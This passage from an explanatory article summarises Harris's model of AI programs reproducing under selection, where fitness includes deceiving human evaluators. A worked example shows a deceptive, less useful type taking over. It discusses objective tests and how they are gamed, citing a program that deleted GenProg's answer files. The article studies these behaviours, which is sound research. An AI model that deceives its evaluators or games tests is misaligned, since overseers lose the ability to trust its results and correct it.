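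The proof depends on both conditions. If each program has only some chance of producing a successor at least as good as itself, average fitness can rise and fall forever, because that successor's own descendants may be worse. If fitness has no upper limit, a new program may be so successful that its descendants outnumber the programs in all the older locked lines, even though many of those descendants are useless.

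High fitness also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. If a single bad program can do unlimited harm, even a tiny chance of producing one may outweigh everything the others achieve.

### When deception earns computing power

Harris then supposes that fitness has two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving the people who evaluate the programs:

fitness = capability + deception.

He assumes that the two parts vary independently, so a deceptive program is as likely as an honest one to design a capable successor. Under the conditions about locked copies and limited fitness, selection then drives both parts to their highest reachable levels, because the total can't reach its maximum unless both do.

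The effect is easier to see in a simpler case. What follows is an illustration and not Harris's theorem. Suppose that there are just two types of program, and each produces only exact copies of itself. The honest type has usefulness 8 and doesn't deceive anyone. The deceptive type has usefulness 6 but gains 4 more points by misleading its evaluators, so its fitness is 10. If they start with equal shares, the deceptive type's share after t generations is

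10ᵗ / (8ᵗ + 10ᵗ).

| Generation | Share of deceptive type | Average fitness | Average usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 9.0 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 75% | 9.5 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 90% | 9.8 | 6.2 |
| 20 | 99% | 10.0 | 6.0 |

An evaluator who saw only the fitness scores would think the programs were improving, although they were becoming less useful. In Harris's theorem, by contrast, usefulness rises along with deception, because programs that are excellent at both can appear. They cannot appear in the illustration, where the more deceptive type is also the less useful one. Which case is closer to reality depends on whether developers can make programs more capable without also making them better at misleading developers.

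People control reproduction in both cases, so by Boudry and Friederich's standard these programs are domesticated. Deception spreads anyway, because the evaluators unknowingly reward it. If the evaluators often caught deceptive programs and cut off their computing power, selection would work against deception. Whether deception spreads therefore depends heavily on how well the evaluators detect it.

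The model also leaves out much that would matter in practice. Its AIs don't communicate, form alliances or change their designs in response to what people do. They can't combine code from different lines, which Boudry and Friederich consider an important feature of real AI development. Harris presents his conclusions as provisional for reasons like these.

Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgment. If no human opinion affects the score, he argues, a system gains nothing by misleading people. In the illustration, an accurate measure of usefulness would give the deceptive type a fitness of 6 and the other type 8, and the deceptive type would fall from half the population to about 5 percent in ten generations.

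Automatic tests also have loopholes, like the one exploited by the program that deleted GenProg's answer files. Harris accepts that this problem would remain. Suppose the less useful type can gain 3 points by exploiting a fault in the test. Its fitness is then 9, against 8 for the more useful type, and after ten generations it makes up about 76 percent of the population. In this example, an objective test helps only if gaming it adds less than 2 points, the difference in real usefulness. Developers would also have to choose which AIs to copy without using human judgment, even for work such as giving advice, where people have no good automatic measure of success.
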